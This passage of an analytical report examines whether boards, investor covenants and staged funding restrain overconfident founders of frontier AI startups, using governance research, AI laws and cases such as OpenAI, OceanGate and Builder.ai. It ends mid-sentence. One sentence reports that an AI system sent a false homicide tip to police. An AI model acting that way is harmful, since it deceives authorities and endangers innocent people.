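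A neolab could easily cross the computing threshold. If a rented chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about $140 million. A company with $1 billion could pay for several such runs and still count as small, because its size under the law depends on the previous year's revenue rather than on what it can spend. New York's original rule would have avoided this problem, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The New York act takes effect in January 2027.

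The EU's threshold is one-tenth as high, or about $14 million of computing at the same prices, and has no revenue test. Companies above it must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the act calls for simpler ways for small companies to comply. By the EU's usual definition, a company with fewer than 250 staff and annual sales under €50 million can qualify as small, however much cash it holds. Discovery Loop, with 43 people and $1.2 billion, might well qualify.

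Computing thresholds would also miss a company that found a way to train AI with much less computing power. A startup that modifies another company's published model can stay below the EU threshold. Under the European Commission's guidance, it generally counts as the new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

None of these laws specifies who inside the company must be able to overrule the founder. California requires large developers to describe how they will make sure they follow their own plans, but lets them choose the method.

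### The commitment of September 2026

The industry's own agreement leaves even more to boards. Executives of the largest AI companies and Donald Trump signed the "morally binding" commitment at the White House on September 29, 2026. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that it encourages companies to adopt internal controls while they train models, name a team responsible for preventing unintended intrusions by their AI, and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg explained that this means each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for ignoring them.

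How much the audit restrains a founder therefore depends on the arrangements in the first table. OpenAI's foundation could replace directors who ignored a worrying report. If a founder can outvote her whole board, the auditor could warn the other directors, but they couldn't act without her. The guests Görgen names came from large companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so it isn't clear that any neolab has made even this promise.

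The government has since taken a firmer line on incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force responded that companies must report security incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". That demand applies after an incident. Under the September commitment, the company still decides whether to release a model.

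## Do boards restrain overconfident leaders?

Independent boards seem to restrain overconfident chief executives at listed companies, at least in how much they invest and how many other companies they buy. It is less clear that the executives make better decisions as a result. Researchers have studied what happens when investors replace a startup's founder or visit her more often, but nobody seems to have measured whether a startup's board makes an overconfident founder more careful. A board may also be unable to use its legal power in practice, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

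### The Sarbanes-Oxley experiment

Companies largely choose their own directors, and an overconfident chief executive may keep independent ones out, so comparing companies with different boards wouldn't show whether boards restrain overconfidence. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, therefore studied a change imposed on companies. After accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, and the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq tightened their own rules. Most listed companies now needed a majority of independent directors on their boards and an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors.

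The researchers scored each chief executive with a version of Malmendier and Tate's method, which treats holding on to profitable stock options as a sign of overconfidence. The score is the average profit on the options she could already have cashed in, divided by the share price. If her options let her buy shares at $10 and they trade at $20, she scores 0.5. The average score was 0.31. The researchers then estimated how the score was related to a company's behavior before and after the law:

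$$Y = \beta C + \gamma (C \times L) + \text{other terms}$$

Here $Y$ is an outcome such as investment, $C$ is the score, and $L$ is 1 from 2002 onwards and 0 before. The link between confidence and the outcome is $\beta$ before the law and $\beta + \gamma$ after it. The estimates below come from *Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (2014), a draft of the same study. The draft had enough data to calculate the score for about 22,000 annual company records. The rows use different units, so estimates can be compared only within a row.

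| Outcome | Link before the law | Change | Link after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, relative to assets | 1.45 | −0.91 | 0.54 |
| Dividends | −0.23 | +0.28 | 0.05 |
| Market value, relative to assets | 0.09 | +0.15 | 0.24 |

After the law, overconfident chief executives still spent more than others, but the extra spending shrank by about 60%. Their companies' share prices also became less volatile. Before the law, research spending added less to a company's market value if its chief executive was overconfident, but this was no longer true afterwards. Their acquisitions also did better in the long run, though investors' immediate reaction to the deals was no better than before.

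Two comparison groups help show whether the law caused these changes. Companies with the least confident chief executives showed none of them, and companies that had already met the new requirements from 1998 to 2001 mostly showed no significant change. The second group is more useful because those companies also went through the dot-com crash just before the law. The option score tends to pick out companies whose shares have soared, and many of them would have cut spending after the crash whatever their boards did. The second group also faced the law's other new rules, such as tougher penalties for fraud, so the difference points to boards.

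A real change can fail to reach statistical significance, however, especially in a small sample. Banerjee and colleagues could check earlier compliance for only about 7,500 records, a third of the total. An effect three times its standard error in 22,000 records would typically be only about 1.75 times its standard error in 7,500, too small to pass the usual significance test. Testing directly whether the change was larger at the companies that had to reform their boards would be more convincing. The draft makes that comparison only for dividends, which also rose at some of the already compliant companies, perhaps because of a tax cut.

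### Better decisions or better accounts?

Some of the improvement in profits may not have been real. The accounting researchers Hsieh, Bedard and Johnstone looked for earnings management, meaning choices that make this year's profit look better without making the company worth more. For example, a company can record a sale in December although the customer may never pay. Johnstone explains in *Can Reaching Corporate Income Goals Result in CEO Overconfidence?* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) that after the law, companies with overconfident chief executives were more likely than others to raise their reported profits this way. The researchers concluded that earnings management accounted for at least some of the better operating performance that Banerjee and colleagues had found.

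They also found that these companies spent unusually little on discretionary items, which normally include advertising and research. Banerjee and colleagues had found a similar fall in selling and administrative costs and interpreted it as restraint. Either interpretation could be right, because cutting an advertising budget saves money if the campaign was a bad idea but only makes this year's profit look better if it was a good one.

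Earnings management is a poor explanation for the fall in capital spending. A company that buys a $100 million factory spreads the cost over many years, so canceling the purchase does little for this year's profit. The evidence that boards reduced spending is therefore stronger than the evidence that they improved performance, which earnings management could more easily explain. A neolab without revenue has no profit to inflate, but its founder could similarly please a more demanding board by choosing the tests on which her model does best.

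### Fewer acquisitions, but not better ones

In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), Malmendier and Tate found that the odds of a company buying another were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive, so acquisitions seemed a good place to look for restraint by boards. Kolasinski and Li (2011), in *Can strong boards and trading experience help CEOs make better decisions?*, tested whether a strong board weakens this link. They counted a board as strong if it had between 4 and 12 members and most were outsiders.

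They instead counted a chief executive as overconfident if she bought her own company's shares within the next two years and those shares did worse over the following six months than those of companies of similar size. Such a chief executive had presumably overrated her company. The table shows how much an overconfident chief executive multiplied the odds of an acquisition.

| | Any acquisition | Acquisition outside the company's industry |
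|---|---|---|
| Strong board | 1.11 | 1.49 |
| Any other board | 1.50 | 2.24 |

Strong boards had no noticeable effect on chief executives whose share purchases made money, which suggests that directors were stopping the right people. The directors did not know how the share purchases would turn out, so they must have been judging the chief executives or the deals directly.

The result for all acquisitions narrowly missed statistical significance, but the result for deals outside the firm's industry was significant. A majority of outside directors made no significant difference unless the board was also small enough. This is hard to square with the Sarbanes-Oxley study, in which independence was supposed to account for most of the effect. Directors on a small board may find it easier to confront a chief executive.

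Strong boards also did not improve the deals that went ahead. Blocking some deals still helped shareholders, because overconfident chief executives' acquisitions did worse than average. Among the large companies with board data, the buyer's share price did about 1.5 percentage points worse around the announcement for these deals.

Kolasinski and Li also doubt a measure of overconfidence very similar to the one Banerjee and colleagues used in the Sarbanes-Oxley study. Both measures rely on the average profit on unused options. Kolasinski and Li found that investors reacted better than usual to acquisitions by chief executives classed as overconfident by this measure, although one would expect overconfident executives' acquisitions to get a worse reaction. Banerjee and colleagues did find a worse reaction. This disagreement is a reason not to rely too heavily on either study, but it helps that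 both found restraint using such different methods.

Losing money seemed to restrain overconfident chief executives as well as a strong board did. After their share purchases went badly, they were less likely than average to buy companies outside their industry. By contrast, the Utah founders who saw their forecasting errors every month did not improve. Perhaps losing one's own money is more persuasive than reading about a mistake.

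### Why boards appoint overconfident leaders

A board that has to restrain an overconfident chief executive has usually appointed her too. *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents a model in which sensible boards quite often appoint overconfident managers. Candidates differ in ability, which the board can't see directly, so it promotes whoever has the best results. Overconfident managers take more risk, and the best results usually come from people who took risks.

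Suppose ten managers are equally able. Eight run their divisions carefully and earn $10 million each. The other two are overconfident and take gambles that are equally likely to earn $20 million or nothing. There is a 75% chance that at least one gamble pays off, so a board that promotes the top earner will choose an overconfident manager three times out of four. Yet only a fifth of the candidates are overconfident, and their average results are no better.

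A board that tolerates some overconfidence isn't necessarily making a mistake. In Goel and Thakor's model, managers dislike risk more than shareholders do, so they turn down some good projects. Moderate overconfidence offsets this caution, but too much leads managers to accept bad projects. An overconfident chief executive also spends too little on finding out whether a project is good, because she thinks she already knows. The board in the model therefore dismisses both very timid and very overconfident chief executives.

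The model predicted that Sarbanes-Oxley would reduce investment, and Banerjee and colleagues later found that it did. But if some managers were already too cautious, part of that reduction may have been harmful. Investors who choose founders by their past successes could face a similar problem. A researcher whose one risky bet at a large laboratory succeeded looks better than an equally good but careful colleague, and investors rarely meet the researchers whose bets failed.

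### From listed companies to startups

It is hard to say how much of this applies to a frontier AI startup. Directors of a listed company can check the chief executive's claims against audited accounts and a share price, while a startup's directors depend mostly on results from the founder's own team. The studies also assessed spending and acquisitions by their value to shareholders. A board that turns down a bad acquisition might still approve a dangerous release, because much of the harm would fall on people other than shareholders.

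The kind of overconfidence may also differ. The measures based on holding on to options or buying more shares identify people who overrate their company's prospects, but in the research on new ventures, overprecision (excessive certainty in one's estimates) looked most harmful after launch. Neither measure would identify someone who is far too sure of a modest forecast.

The stock exchanges' rules also exempt a company from needing a majority of independent directors if one person or group holds more than half of the votes for directors. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about founders with super-voting shares, and none about a founder who can outvote her whole board, as Mira Murati reportedly could under the 2025 terms.

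Independent directors also have a different role in startups, where they can break ties between executives and investors. Ewens and Malenko (2025) tracked the boards of 7,780 American startups from 2002 to 2017 in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*. After the first financing, control by founders and other executives was the most common arrangement, at 47% of companies. After the second, 36% had shared control, in which neither executives nor investors had a majority. By the fourth, investors controlled 62% of boards.

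Ewens and Malenko argue that independent directors mediate between founders and investors. If investors want to sell the company and the founder doesn't, each side may prefer giving a neutral director the deciding vote to risking an outright loss. Independent directors were about 19% more likely to hold the deciding vote after the first financing if an investor had often replaced chief executives before. They were less likely to hold it if the investors had already backed the same founder in another company. If the founder and the investors are overconfident about the same idea, independent directors may have little to mediate.

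The decline in investor control that Broughman and Wansley describe also appears after the second financing. At that stage, investors controlled 60% of boards among startups that first raised money in 2003, but only about 25% among those that first raised it in 2013. Ewens and Malenko find that investors get more control when a startup needs more of their money and less when founders have more bargaining power. These effects oppose each other at neolabs, which need enormous sums but have investors competing to provide them.

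Neolabs may also raise too much money too early for their founders to lose control of the board in the usual way. A typical founder gives up control gradually because she has to return to investors every year or two. A founder who raises $1 billion in her first round has as much money as a mature company at a stage when founders usually still control the board. If she doesn't need to raise more for five years, the independent director who normally joins with the second financing may not join until then.

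### Does it help to replace the founder?

The most drastic way a board can restrain a founder is to replace them. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) found evidence that this improves a startup's performance on average. They studied 11,929 American startups founded between 1995 and 2008, about 15% of which had replaced at least one founder. Those startups were less likely to go public or be acquired, but this doesn't show that replacement hurt them, because investors are more likely to replace a founder when the company is already in trouble.

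To get around this, Ewens and Marx used changes in state laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. When a state makes these agreements easier to enforce, fewer experienced executives are free to take over a startup, so investors replace fewer founders. Fourteen states made enforcement easier or harder, for reasons unrelated to any one startup's prospects. Ewens and Marx found that replacing a founder because of these changes made a startup more likely to go public or be sold on attractive terms. The benefit was greater when the founder had held a top job, and seemed greater when the founder left the company completely.

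This method works only if the changes affected startups through founder replacement alone. That is doubtful, because non-compete agreements also determine whether a startup can hire engineers from its rivals and whether its own engineers can leave. Ewens also disclosed that he advises and invests in the venture firm that provided the data. This doesn't make the result wrong, but a replication by researchers without such a tie would be useful.

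Other evidence is less favorable to replacement. *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs* (Chen, 2021) covers 4,172 Danish startups. Those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, though the survivors grew considerably faster. *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide) examines startups after the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. Growth and profits fell and stayed lower, and sales at the larger startups were about 60% lower on average. This seemed to be mainly because the founders themselves had been valuable, not because changing leaders was disruptive.

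These results can all be true because death removes good and bad founders alike, while a board can pick the ones whose companies would do better without them and find a successor first. But the figures on deaths show how badly a company could do if its board removed the wrong founder. None of these studies measured overconfidence, so the founders who lost their jobs may have been bad at managing a growing company rather than overconfident.

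### What investors do with their influence

Most investors influence founders by monitoring the company rather than by dismissing anyone. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend tested whether monitoring matters by studying new airline routes that shortened venture capitalists' trips to companies they had already invested in. Because the investment came first, the results can't be due to investors picking better companies. The data covered 22,986 companies between 1977 and 2006, and the new routes saved an average of 126 minutes per round trip.

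After a direct flight route opened, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, and other inventors cited each patent 5.8% more often. The probability of a stock-market listing or a valuable sale rose by 1.4%. A booming city might attract both airlines and good startups, so the researchers allowed for local conditions at both ends of the route. The benefits came mainly from visits by the lead investor, who usually does most of the monitoring. In a separate survey of 306 venture capitalists, almost 90% agreed that they would visit more often if there were a direct flight.

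Involved investors seem to help, but they may do so by introducing customers or finding staff rather than by telling the founder that she is wrong. Investors also want more patents and listings, and a company could have both while taking more risk.

Investors on a board may encourage risk. *Venture Capitalist Directors and Managerial Incentives* (Litov, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,707 listed companies that venture capitalists had not funded, and compared those with and without directors from venture capital. When such directors sat on the pay committee, the chief executive gained more from increases in the share price and in its volatility.

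Stock options produce the second effect. Suppose an option lets the chief executive buy a share for $10. If the share is equally likely to end up worth $9 or $11, the option is worth 50 cents on average. If the share is equally likely to end up worth $5 or $15, the option is worth $2.50 on average, although the share's average value is $10 in both cases. A chief executive with many options therefore has a good reason to take risks.

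The same venture capital directors favored growth targets over profit targets. Companies were more likely to dismiss their chief executive after poor share performance if these directors sat on the committees that handle appointments and governance. So these directors may be willing to confront a chief executive, but over poor results rather than excessive risk. This fits Broughman and Wansley's theory that venture funds want more risk than founders do. A board like this would share an overconfident founder's preference for risk until something went wrong.

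### When the threat of review hides bad news

Banks provide the best evidence on whether oversight reduces escalation of commitment, because they have to estimate their losses on failing projects. A bank sets aside a provision when it expects to lose money on a loan, and writes the loan off when it no longer expects repayment. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years. After senior managers left, banks made larger provisions and wrote off more bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict later departures, so the banks don't seem to have simply been dismissing managers over bad loans.

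Self-justification would explain this, since new managers have no need to defend their predecessors' loans. But they also have a selfish reason to write loans off. They can blame the losses on the previous managers, and a bad first year makes the following years look better, so they might give up on some loans too soon. Researchers could test this by checking whether borrowers later repaid an unusually large share of the loans that new managers had written off.

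A new research chief at a neolab would have a similar incentive to cancel inherited projects. That incentive could end some failing projects that might otherwise continue for years, but a company that changed leaders often could also repeatedly abandon good ideas.

Closer review can also discourage people from reporting problems. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, examined lending decisions at a bank that monitored its loan officers more closely, or gave a loan to a different officer, when a borrower became riskier. Both measures reduced escalation, but some officers avoided the extra attention by not downgrading borrowers who were getting into trouble.

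Officers who hide failing loans for fear of a review can cancel out its benefit. Suppose a bank has 100 failing loans, and its officers would stop lending on 30 of them without a review. A review stops lending on 80% of the failing loans that officers report. If they report 90, it stops lending on 72. If they report only 30 and keep lending on the rest, it stops lending on 24, which is fewer than if there had been no review.

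A board that steps in whenever a founder reports a missed milestone could encourage her to describe the result as ambiguous or redefine the milestone. AI researchers can usually find some measure on which a model has improved. The board would be more likely to hear bad news if someone other than the founder reported the results, or if it punished late reports more than missed targets.

### Having the power and being able to use it

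OpenAI's board had full legal authority to dismiss Sam Altman on November 17, 2023. It controlled the company through a nonprofit, and no shareholder could overrule it. The directors said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave the public few details. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to accept. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

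OpenAI's staff had several reasons to want Sam Altman back after the board dismissed him. Many were loyal to him, and they had heard little evidence against him. They also stood to lose money, because a planned deal would have let them sell shares at a reported valuation of $86 billion. A board that dismisses a popular chief executive needs most employees to stay and someone to keep paying for computing power, and OpenAI's directors had secured neither.

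Altman's dismissal isn't evidence about overconfidence. Stokel-Walker recounts that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety. The review also concluded that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. His reinstatement could therefore be seen as either a failure of oversight or a correction of the board's mistake. Either way, a board that can't use its power to dismiss a leader may have to rely on smaller powers. Delaying a release by a month, for example, would give employees much less reason to revolt.

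OceanGate's board placed no check on the company's co-founder and chief executive, Stockton Rush. The company took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, which imploded in June 2023, killing Rush and the four other people aboard. The deaths were preventable, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025). Rush was also the board's secretary, the chief pilot and the primary investor. Divernet quotes the investigators' conclusion that these roles gradually gave him "centralised and dominant control" over every decision. The Daily Beast reports that he set the safety limits and had the final say on operations, with too little input from anyone else.

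People inside and outside OceanGate warned its leader about safety. In January 2018 the company dismissed its director of marine operations, an employee, not a board member, after a meeting about his safety concerns. That March, experts from the submersible industry warned that OceanGate's approach could have "catastrophic" results, according to Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*. The federal workplace safety regulator did not follow up a whistleblower's complaint, as The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan* (2025) reports. By 2023 the company was short of money and left Titan outdoors through a Canadian winter, which damaged the hull, according to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*.

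Rush was aboard when Titan imploded, so having his own life at stake did not prevent the disaster. Requiring AI founders to share in the losses they cause might discourage reckless gambles, but it would not stop a founder who sincerely believed her system was safe. However, the investigators also accused Rush of deliberately misrepresenting the company's compliance with safety standards (The Washington Times, 2025), so misjudgment alone can't explain what happened.

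Directors also need to understand what they are overseeing. According to a Ladders article about Kraft, whose meta-analysis compared the kinds of overconfidence in new ventures, a powerful board without expertise may still fail to contain an overconfident chief executive. At OceanGate, some of the experts were employees whom Rush could dismiss. The researchers who best understand a neolab's new training method also usually work for its founder. Its directors would learn more if those researchers could speak to them without the founder present, and if she could not dismiss anyone for doing so.

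## Do investor covenants restrain overconfident leaders?

Lenders restrain companies that break a covenant. These companies invest less afterwards, and their chief executives are more likely to lose their jobs. Overconfident chief executives seem to break covenants more often, which gives lenders more chances to step in. But lenders usually act only after something has gone wrong, and to protect their own money. Nearly all the evidence comes from established companies with revenue, which most neolabs don't have.

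A lender can act without the board's agreement once the borrower has broken a covenant, whereas a director who doubts the founder must persuade a majority of the board.

### Vetoes and shifts of control

Equity investors' vetoes over a sale, heavy borrowing or new senior shares do little to restrain a founder who persists with a failing approach. A founder with $1 billion in the bank can spend another year on a method that isn't working without selling the company, borrowing or issuing shares, so these vetoes don't apply.

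Some contracts also give investors more control if the company does badly. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) examined the contracts for 213 investments in 119 American startups, most of them from the late 1990s. The table shows who held a majority of the shareholder votes.

| Majority of votes | Founders meet every target and stay | Founders miss targets or leave early |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 53% | 69% |
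| Founders | 24% | 12% |
| Neither | 24% | 19% |

Much of the shift in voting control may come from founders who leave before they have earned all their shares, rather than from an automatic check on founders who fail. In 40% of the financings, voting rights depended on the founder staying at the company, while only about 6% tied them to financial results. In one of that 6%, investors gained voting control if profit before interest and taxes fell below an agreed amount.

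Investors could also take over the board in about 18% of cases, almost always because the company had missed a payment it owed them. Most contracts let investors demand their money back after several years, typically five. A founder could therefore miss technical targets for years without losing control of the board.

Kaplan and Stromberg described the contracts but did not test whether they led to better decisions. The contracts they studied also predate the shift towards founder-friendly terms, so neolab investors may have weaker rights.

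### What happens after a breach

Lenders typically check a company's accounts against its covenants every quarter. If the company breaks one, the lender can demand the whole loan back, even if the company has made every payment on time. Lenders rarely do so, and instead use the threat to renegotiate. In 2005, for example, Digital Generation Systems' lenders waived a breach but cut the company's credit line from $15 million to $4.5 million and halved the amount it could spend on equipment and buildings.

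It is hard to measure how much difference lenders make, because a company that breaks a covenant is usually doing badly and might have cut its spending anyway. Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, got around this by looking at what happens right at the threshold. If a covenant requires a company to be worth at least $1 billion after debts, a company worth $1.05 billion is much like one worth $0.95 billion, except that only the second has handed its lender the right to step in. They estimated

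$$I = \beta B + f(d) + \text{other terms}$$

where $I$ is investment, $B$ is 1 after a breach and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the distance from the threshold. The smooth function $f$ captures the gradual effect of a company's health, so $\beta$ measures the sudden change at the line.

Researchers studied loans from 1994 to 2005 that required borrowers to keep either a minimum net worth or enough short-term assets to cover short-term debts. About a third of the borrowers broke the covenant at some point, and their investment fell by about 13% afterward. The drop was nearly the same among companies close to the threshold. The result also held when the researchers controlled for signs that companies had adjusted their accounts to stay just above the threshold.

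Spending fell much more at companies with a lot of cash, and at companies borrowing from a lender they had never dealt with before. This suggests that lenders cut spending most where they had most reason to distrust it. However, Chava and Roberts warn against calling the cuts good or bad, since a lender can stop either a wasteful project or a promising one.

Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) found in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value* that between 10% and 20% of listed American companies outside finance reported a covenant breach in any given year. In a draft of the study, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2009) report that the chance of a chief executive being forced out rose from about 1.5% before a breach to about 4% in the following quarter. Over the next three quarters, operating cash flow rose by an annualised 5% of assets. The companies' shares then returned about five percentage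 points a year more than similarly risky shares.

Companies often recover from a bad year without help, but the researchers tested for this and concluded that it couldn't explain the rebound. So lenders seem to help on average, and shareholders benefit too. The study doesn't show that lenders were correcting overconfidence, because nobody measured the beliefs of the executives who lost their jobs. The typical company in breach also had positive operating cash flow, so its lender could cut new projects and leave a working business, whereas a neolab has no business apart from its new projects.

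### Which contracts do optimistic founders accept?

Landier and Thesmar (2006) argue in *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* that an overconfident founder will accept a contract that lets a lender take control if she fails. She is sure she will succeed, so she thinks she gives up nothing by agreeing.

Suppose a founder borrows $10 million and has a 60% chance of good early sales. If early sales are bad, the best plan is a cautious one that earns $12 million. With a long-term loan, she repays $10 million either way. With a short-term loan, the lender takes over the company if early sales are bad, so it can accept a smaller repayment if sales are good. The table shows what she gives the lender, in millions of dollars.

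| | Good sales (60%) | Bad sales (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Short-term loan | 8.7 | 12 | 10 |

The loans cost the same on average. A realistic founder who dislikes risk chooses the long-term loan, because she keeps $2 million if sales are bad. An optimist who is certain of good sales compares $8.7 million with $10 million and takes the short-term loan. That loan also puts the lender in charge when the optimist would have continued the ambitious plan.

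Landier and Thesmar tested the idea on French businesses that started or changed hands in 1994 and 1998. They counted a founder as too optimistic if, for example, she expected the business to develop but its sales then grew by less than 3%. More optimistic founders relied slightly more on short-term credit. Because a single wrong forecast can be bad luck, the researchers used founders' errors three years later to identify lasting optimism, which made the estimated effect about ten times as large. A typical difference in optimism was then associated with a 20-percentage-point difference in the share of bank debt that was short-term.

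The larger figure is valid only if a founder's later errors are otherwise unrelated to her first loan, an assumption the researchers call a leap of faith. It also excludes businesses that closed within five years. Still, the basic pattern appeared in both years, one just after a recession and the other during an expansion. Chicago Booth's *The Implications of Optimism* reports that optimists with short-term debt also tended to perform better, which is what we would expect if lenders were forcing them to adapt.

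Infuehr and Laux argue in *Managerial Optimism and Debt Covenants* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) that an optimistic manager dislikes promising a large repayment if her project succeeds, because she thinks success is likely. She therefore offers lenders a tighter covenant in exchange for a smaller repayment. In their model, lenders then close some optimists' projects that were worth continuing. A founder's optimism could thus cause her company to close early even if its project was as good as anyone else's.

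### Do overconfident executives break more covenants?

Infuehr and Laux knew of no test of their prediction in 2020, but several studies have since supported it. *CEO overconfidence and debt covenant violations* (Lartey and Danso, 2022) found that companies with overconfident chief executives had stricter covenants and broke them more often, even after accounting for the strictness. *Managerial overconfidence and bank loan covenant usage* (Voon, Lin and Ma, 2022) also found more covenants and tighter ones. Both papers attribute the strict terms to lenders who insisted on them for protection. In Infuehr and Laux's model the founder volunteers these terms, but the contract would look the same under either explanation.

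The evidence is mixed. *CEO Optimism and the Cost of Bank Debt* found that banks imposed fewer covenants on companies with moderately optimistic chief executives, and charged more if the chief executive was very optimistic or not optimistic at all. That fits Goel and Thakor's argument that some overconfidence is good for shareholders. Lartey and Danso also found that overconfident chief executives could reduce covenant breaches at companies with low credit ratings, which are probably the most similar to startups.

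The risk of breaching a covenant might make a founder more careful, but an overconfident founder is the least likely to worry about it. Adam, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *Managerial Biases and Debt Contract Design*, studied loans whose interest rate depends on how well the company does. Overconfident managers were six percentage points more likely to choose such loans, which made up about half of all loans. They particularly liked those with a rate that starts low and rises if results worsen. Their companies then did worse than others with the same kind of loan, and more often faced a large rate increase.

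Suppose that breaking a covenant would cost a company $10 million and the true chance of breaking it is 30%. The expected cost is $3 million, but a founder who puts the chance at 3% would estimate it at $300,000. She may therefore sign a strict covenant and then do little to avoid breaking it.

### Builder.ai

A lender's check on a company can come late, as it did at Builder.ai. The London company, which let businesses create smartphone apps quickly, wasn't a frontier AI startup, but investors had valued it at about $1.5 billion. Silicon Canals reported that Builder.ai borrowed $50 million in October 2024 from lenders led by the Israeli firm Viola Credit. The table is based on Sun's *Startup Builder.ai overestimated sales by 300% to key creditors*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

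| Date | Event | Estimate of 2024 sales |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loan | Company gives lenders a forecast | $220 million |
| December 2024 | Founder asks for more money, and the board investigates | Near $100 million |
| By February 2025 | Board forces out the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, approves $75 million in new money and appoints an auditor | |
| May 2025 | After the audit, lenders seize about $37 million | About $50 million |

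The lenders could take the money straight from the company's bank accounts. Sun reports that the gap between forecast and actual sales was one of their reasons for the seizure. The loan contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell which of its terms allowed it.

Builder.ai's trouble had started well before the loan. The company later cut its 2023 sales figure from $180 million to around $45 million, according to a Financial Times report cited in DealStreetAsia's *Potentially bogus sales, revised down revenues triggered Builder.ai collapse*. The Stack reported that its latest public accounts when it borrowed, for the year to March 2023, showed revenue of £23 million. The forecast was more than seven times that. A gap that size was a good reason to ask for an audit before lending, even though fast-growing startups sometimes multiply their sales.

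None of this shows that Duggal was overconfident. Former employees alleged the company had inflated its sales figures, and his successor as chief executive said customer discounts might explain the discrepancies. Bloomberg's *Builder.ai Ex-CFO Subpoenaed in US for Auditor Communications* (2025) reported that American investigators were looking into possible fraud. If someone knew the numbers were false, the problem was not a biased forecast. Duggal did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment on the forecast.

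The lenders recovered about three quarters of their loan. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) reported that the company had only $5 million left and could no longer pay its staff. It had held $7 million when the new chief executive arrived, so much of the money the lenders took had probably come from the shareholders' rescue. Around 200 former employees in Britain couldn't claim government redundancy support because the company hadn't appointed administrators there, according to BusinessCloud (2025).

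According to Sun, the board had replaced Duggal in the top job with Manpreet Ratia, an executive from one of the company's investors. That was about three months before the seizure, so the seizure, which ended the company, did not restrain Duggal.

A lender to a neolab might notice trouble even later. Suppose a company with $1 billion spends $200 million a year and promises its lender to keep six months' spending in the bank. It would break that promise only after four and a half years. A covenant on sales would be useless until the company had revenue. An earlier check would have to depend on technical results, as some staged funding does.

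### Could a covenant make AI safer?

A company could make safety promises in a financing contract, such as to let outsiders test each model before release or to keep a minimum number of safety staff. There is no well-known case of a neolab making such a promise to its investors, but the contracts are mostly private, so it is unknown whether any has.

A few existing arrangements come close to a safety condition. When the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, largely out of concern about AI risk, its head joined OpenAI's board, which gave the funder one vote but no veto. Cloud providers' standard terms usually let them suspend customers who use their computers for illegal or harmful purposes, but that is different from checking whether a model is dangerous. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to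 have built artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's commercial rights depended on whether it had. The agreement shows that companies can make a contract depend on an outside technical judgment, although this one isn't a safety condition.

Who can waive the promise also matters. In the earlier example, a release would raise a company's value by $100 million but have a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm and bankrupting the company. A lender who is owed $200 million gains nothing from the higher value and could lose the whole loan, so it would prefer that the company wait. But its expected loss is only $2 million, so the company could offer it $3 million for a waiver, and shareholders would still gain about $57 million on average. Outsiders would bear most of the harm but have no say, so a safety covenant would protect them better if the lender needed an independent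 body's consent to waive it.

If a lender demands its money back when a company fails a safety test, the company may fire its safety staff or rush out a product to raise cash. It would be better for the contract to bar the model's release until it passes. Some corporate debt already restricts certain actions once a company crosses a threshold, while leaving shareholders in control. Bräuning, Ivashina and Ozdagli (2023), in *High-Yield Debt Covenants and Their Real Effects*, found that investment fell sharply at that point, so a restriction can change what a company does without putting the lender in charge.

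The hardest part may be getting a founder to sign a safety covenant. An optimistic founder might ask for little in return, since she expects to pass every test. But a founder who fears delay can choose another investor, and investors competing to fund a popular new AI lab have little reason to insist. A large supplier of chips or cloud computing might have more bargaining power, at least while computing is scarce, although it also earns more when its customers train more models.

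## Does funding in stages stop failing projects?

Funding in stages can make a losing project worth funding, but only if bad results end the funding. Venture investors seem to keep funding companies after the odds of success have worsened, and young drug companies push weak drugs into further trials more often than mature companies do. Some AI startups also raise money in stages, but the rounds can come so close together that nobody learns anything in between.

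### What a stage is worth

Suppose a project costs $100 million now and $900 million later, and success pays $5 billion. Early results are good 20% of the time, after which the project has a 50% chance of success. After bad results it has none. Investors who commit everything at the start pay $1 billion for a 10% chance of $5 billion, so they lose $500 million on average. If they stop after bad results, their average gain in millions of dollars is

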